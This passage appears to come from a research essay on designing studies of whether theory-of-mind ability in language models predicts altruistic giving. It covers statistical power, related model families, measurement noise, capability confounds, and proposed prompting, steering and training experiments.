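Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a relationship of a given size. Andric calculated that 24 models gave a 71% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. If the true correlation is 0.20, about the size of the link between theory of mind and prosocial behaviour in children, the chance falls to about 15%.

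To detect a correlation *r* with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

*n* = 3 + (2.8 / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

A study needs about 29 models to detect a correlation of *r* = 0.5 (*z* = 0.549) and about 194 to detect one of *r* = 0.20 (*z* = 0.203). Andric describes the 24-model study as the largest comparison of altruistic behaviour across models to date.

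A small study can also mislead when it does find a correlation. With 24 models, a correlation has to exceed 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.20, any significant positive result will be at least double the true value.

### Models from the same family

The 194 models have to be independent, but models from one company often share training data and methods. Seven of Andric's 24 models came from OpenAI, and six of the 14 Hanabi players were versions of Llama. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the two are related even if another company built the model that existed before distillation.

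Suppose that *n* models come from families of *m* models each. Two models from the same family have a correlation of *a* in their test scores and *b* in their giving. For testing whether scores and giving are related, the models are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *a* × *b*)

independent ones. If 24 models come from eight families of three, and *a* and *b* are both 0.7, they are worth 24 / (1 + 2 × 0.49), or about 12. The researcher would then need about 384 models to do the work of 194.

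This loss occurs only if models from the same family tend to score alike on both measures. If they were no more alike in giving than unrelated models, *b* would be zero and all 24 models would count in full. Andric found no significant differences between providers in altruistic choices, which is mildly reassuring. But every provider except OpenAI contributed at most four models, so the study could have detected only large differences.

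### Noisy scores and ceilings

Noise in the theory-of-mind scores weakens a correlation just as the effects of wording do. If the scores have a reliability of 0.7, and giving has the 0.31 from the earlier single-wording example, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as

0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.31) = 0.23

With one wording of the prompt, detecting the correlation takes about 140 models, compared with 29 if both measures were perfectly reliable. Using ten wordings raises the reliability of the giving measure to 0.82 and the observed correlation to 0.38, so about 50 models are enough. Writing nine more prompts is much easier than finding 90 more models.

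If the true correlation is only 0.20, a single wording would reduce it to 0.09, and the study would need about 900 models.

Repeating a test doesn't fix ceiling effects, where nearly every model gets full marks. In Andric's word-sorting task, 42% of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1. In a pilot that offered a selfish, a balanced and an altruistic option, every model chose the balanced one every time. Choices that never vary can't be correlated with anything, so the pilot correlation of −0.63 must have come from other data.

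A study of generosity could find little variation in either measure, with most models passing the familiar false-belief stories and most splitting the money evenly. Testing only the best models reduces the variation further. A true correlation of 0.5 across all models would fall to about 0.28 in a group whose theory-of-mind ability varies half as much.

Harder tests can solve the first part of the problem. *ZenGen* (2026) introduces SoMBench, which has 3,481 expert-checked questions about mental states, relationships and social norms. The best of 20 models answered 72.08% correctly, and scores were well below perfect in every group of skills. In tests of giving, researchers can remove the even split from the options, as Andric did in most of the later scenarios, or change the situation so that giving half is no longer the obvious answer.

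### General capability

A model that is better at mathematics, programming and following long instructions will probably also do better on theory-of-mind tests. If general capability also affects how much a model gives in games, test scores and giving will be correlated across models even if understanding other people has no effect on generosity.

Suppose capability correlates at 0.8 with test scores and at 0.5 with giving, and nothing else connects test scores to giving. Test scores and giving will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This is twice the correlation found in children, and a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence that theory of mind makes models generous.

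The bias could also be negative. Li and Shirado's reasoning models gave less than their simpler counterparts. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities*, GPT-3.5 rated its willingness to help at 4.9 out of 7 on average, while the more capable GPT-4o rated its own at 4.1. If capability had a correlation of −0.5 with giving, it would produce a false correlation of −0.4 between perspective-taking and giving, or hide a real positive one.

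A researcher can measure capability separately and calculate the partial correlation, which is the link that remains among models of equal capability. If test scores and giving have a correlation of 0.5 in the first example, the partial correlation is

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.19

So most of the apparent link would come from capability. The correction works fully only if the capability score is accurate. If the score's reliability were 0.8 instead of 1, the correction would leave a partial correlation of about 0.13 in the example where understanding has no effect.

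Researchers disagree about how closely capability and social skill are related. Wang and colleagues call them "largely orthogonal", because some models that do about equally well on technical benchmarks differ widely in *Social Arena*. Yet the small models in their study ranked lowest, as one would expect if capability mattered. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, neither larger models nor standard reasoning methods reliably improve strategic social behaviour. A study of giving would therefore have to measure the relationship in the models it tests.

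### A study that could decide the question

A better study would combine a comparison across models with an experiment that changes perspective-taking within each one.

A good comparison across models would start with new theory-of-mind questions that the researchers keep private until every model has answered them. At the 2026 workshop, the psychologist Geoff Bird urged researchers to abandon inadequate tests and argued that generalising across contexts is central to theory of mind. The questions should therefore cover many kinds of situation, and some tasks should require the model to act on what it infers.

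A test of perspective-taking should not give extra marks for friendly answers. *ZenGen* warns that on existing tests of social interaction, a model can get credit for being agreeable or generally prosocial without understanding the situation. Scores on such a test would correlate with giving in games because both reflect niceness. Researchers could avoid this by including stories in which the correct inference is unflattering, for example that a charming colleague is lying.

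The dictator games would use at least ten wordings and several amounts of money. Tak and colleagues similarly used several equivalent instructions and every whole-dollar pot from $5 to $15. The cost of helping can also vary. In one version of the game in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, the recipient gets 25 cents for each dollar the dictator gives up.

Each model would also face three kinds of recipient:

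- **Comfortable.** The recipient has everything she needs.
- **Stated need.** The prompt says that she can't afford her medicine tonight.
- **Hinted need.** She mentions that she has been cutting her tablets in half until payday.

Comparing the comfortable recipient with the one whose need is stated repeats the earlier test for compassion. The hint also tests understanding, because a model that responds to stated need but gives much less when the need is only hinted at may have missed the hint.

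To control for capability, the researchers would test mathematics, programming and reading, and check that each model understands the rules of the game.

### Changing perspective-taking alone

The experimental part is the hardest, because most ways of changing a model's theory of mind also change something else.

Prompting is the easiest method. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. In one condition, the model first predicted what the employer would do, and that prediction determined its choice. This raised GPT-4.1's average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people earned.

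Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this method (22.4 instead of 14.2), although it predicted the employer's move less accurately than a coin toss. Something other than accurate prediction seems to have helped. The model kept the payoff in this game, so the experiment shows that a perspective-taking prompt can serve self-interest.

Researchers could also damage a model's theory-of-mind ability and test whether it then gives less. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that altering as little as 0.001% of a model's parameters significantly changed its theory-of-mind performance. But the alteration also disrupted how the model tracks word positions and context. If the altered model gave less, that might be because it no longer understood the instructions properly.

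Researchers can also steer a model's internal activity. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering towards altruism raised the amounts that a model shared. Strong steering away from altruism also raised them in the dictator and ultimatum games, although it should have lowered them. At such strengths, the model's choices sometimes contradicted its reasoning, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Any steering study therefore needs to test several strengths and check that the model still works normally. Steering towards altruism also changes generosity directly, so it can't show what theory of mind does. To show that, researchers would need to steer the model's perspective-taking instead.

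Further training looks more promising. *ZenGen* describes a training method that consistently improved models' scores on five benchmarks of social reasoning. But it includes reasoning about norms in social intelligence, so the training might also teach a model that it ought to share. A study of giving would have to remove everything about fairness, kindness and money from the training, and train the model only to work out what people know, want and feel.

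A second copy of each model would receive the same amount of training on puzzles that have nothing to do with people. Both copies would then take all the tests again. The training has worked as intended if the first copy improves more on theory of mind while the two remain equal in capability, in following instructions and in how much they give when the need is stated. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) uses similar logic to examine whether suppressing models' claims to be conscious or have emotions also harms their theory of mind, and concludes that it need not.

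That last check on stated need is strict, and someone who thinks understanding leads to generosity could fairly object that better understanding may itself make a model care more. A rise in gifts for stated need could then be a real effect, so the researchers should report it and not discard the models that show it. They could test for general agreeableness in other ways, such as checking whether the trained copy has become more likely to accept a user's false claims.

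This experiment needs far fewer models than a correlation does, because it compares each model with its own copy. Suppose perspective-taking training raises gifts by an average of 4 percentage points more than puzzle training, and this difference has a standard deviation of 4 points across models. About ten unrelated models would then give 80% power.

### What each view predicts

| Result | Understanding leads to generosity | Understanding and caring are separate | Allocations repeat what people have written |
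|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between test scores and giving, among equally capable models | Positive | Near zero, or different from one group of models to another | Near zero |
| Gifts after perspective-taking training | Rise, especially when need is hinted at | Rise for hinted need only in models that already respond to stated need | Stay the same |
| Gifts in unfamiliar stories with the same payoffs | Follow what the recipient wants and needs | Follow the model's goals | Change when the story no longer resembles a familiar one about sharing |

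The first row would be the least informative. A positive correlation would count against the other two views, but an imperfect capability score could produce a spurious one. A correlation close to zero would not distinguish between the separation view and the repetition view, since both predict it.

The training experiment is more informative, particularly for models that give no more to a recipient in stated need than to a comfortable one. These models are told about the need and don't respond to it. If perspective-taking training made them give more to people in need, that would be strong evidence against the separation view. If the training had no effect on them, but led models that already responded to stated need to respond to hints of need as well, that would suggest that understanding helps models recognize need when they are already disposed to respond to it.

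Adding an ultimatum game would help identify self-interest. Perspective-taking training should make a selfish model's offers in that game more profitable without increasing how much it gives in a dictator game.

The repetition view is testable only if its defenders say in advance which text a model is following. They might predict that a model will give more to someone who can't afford medicine, a common situation in stories about charity, than to someone with an equally serious but unusual problem, such as a beekeeper who needs $8 tonight to save her only hive. If models gave the same amount to both, and less to a beekeeper whose hive was safe, a memorised story about charity would explain the results poorly.
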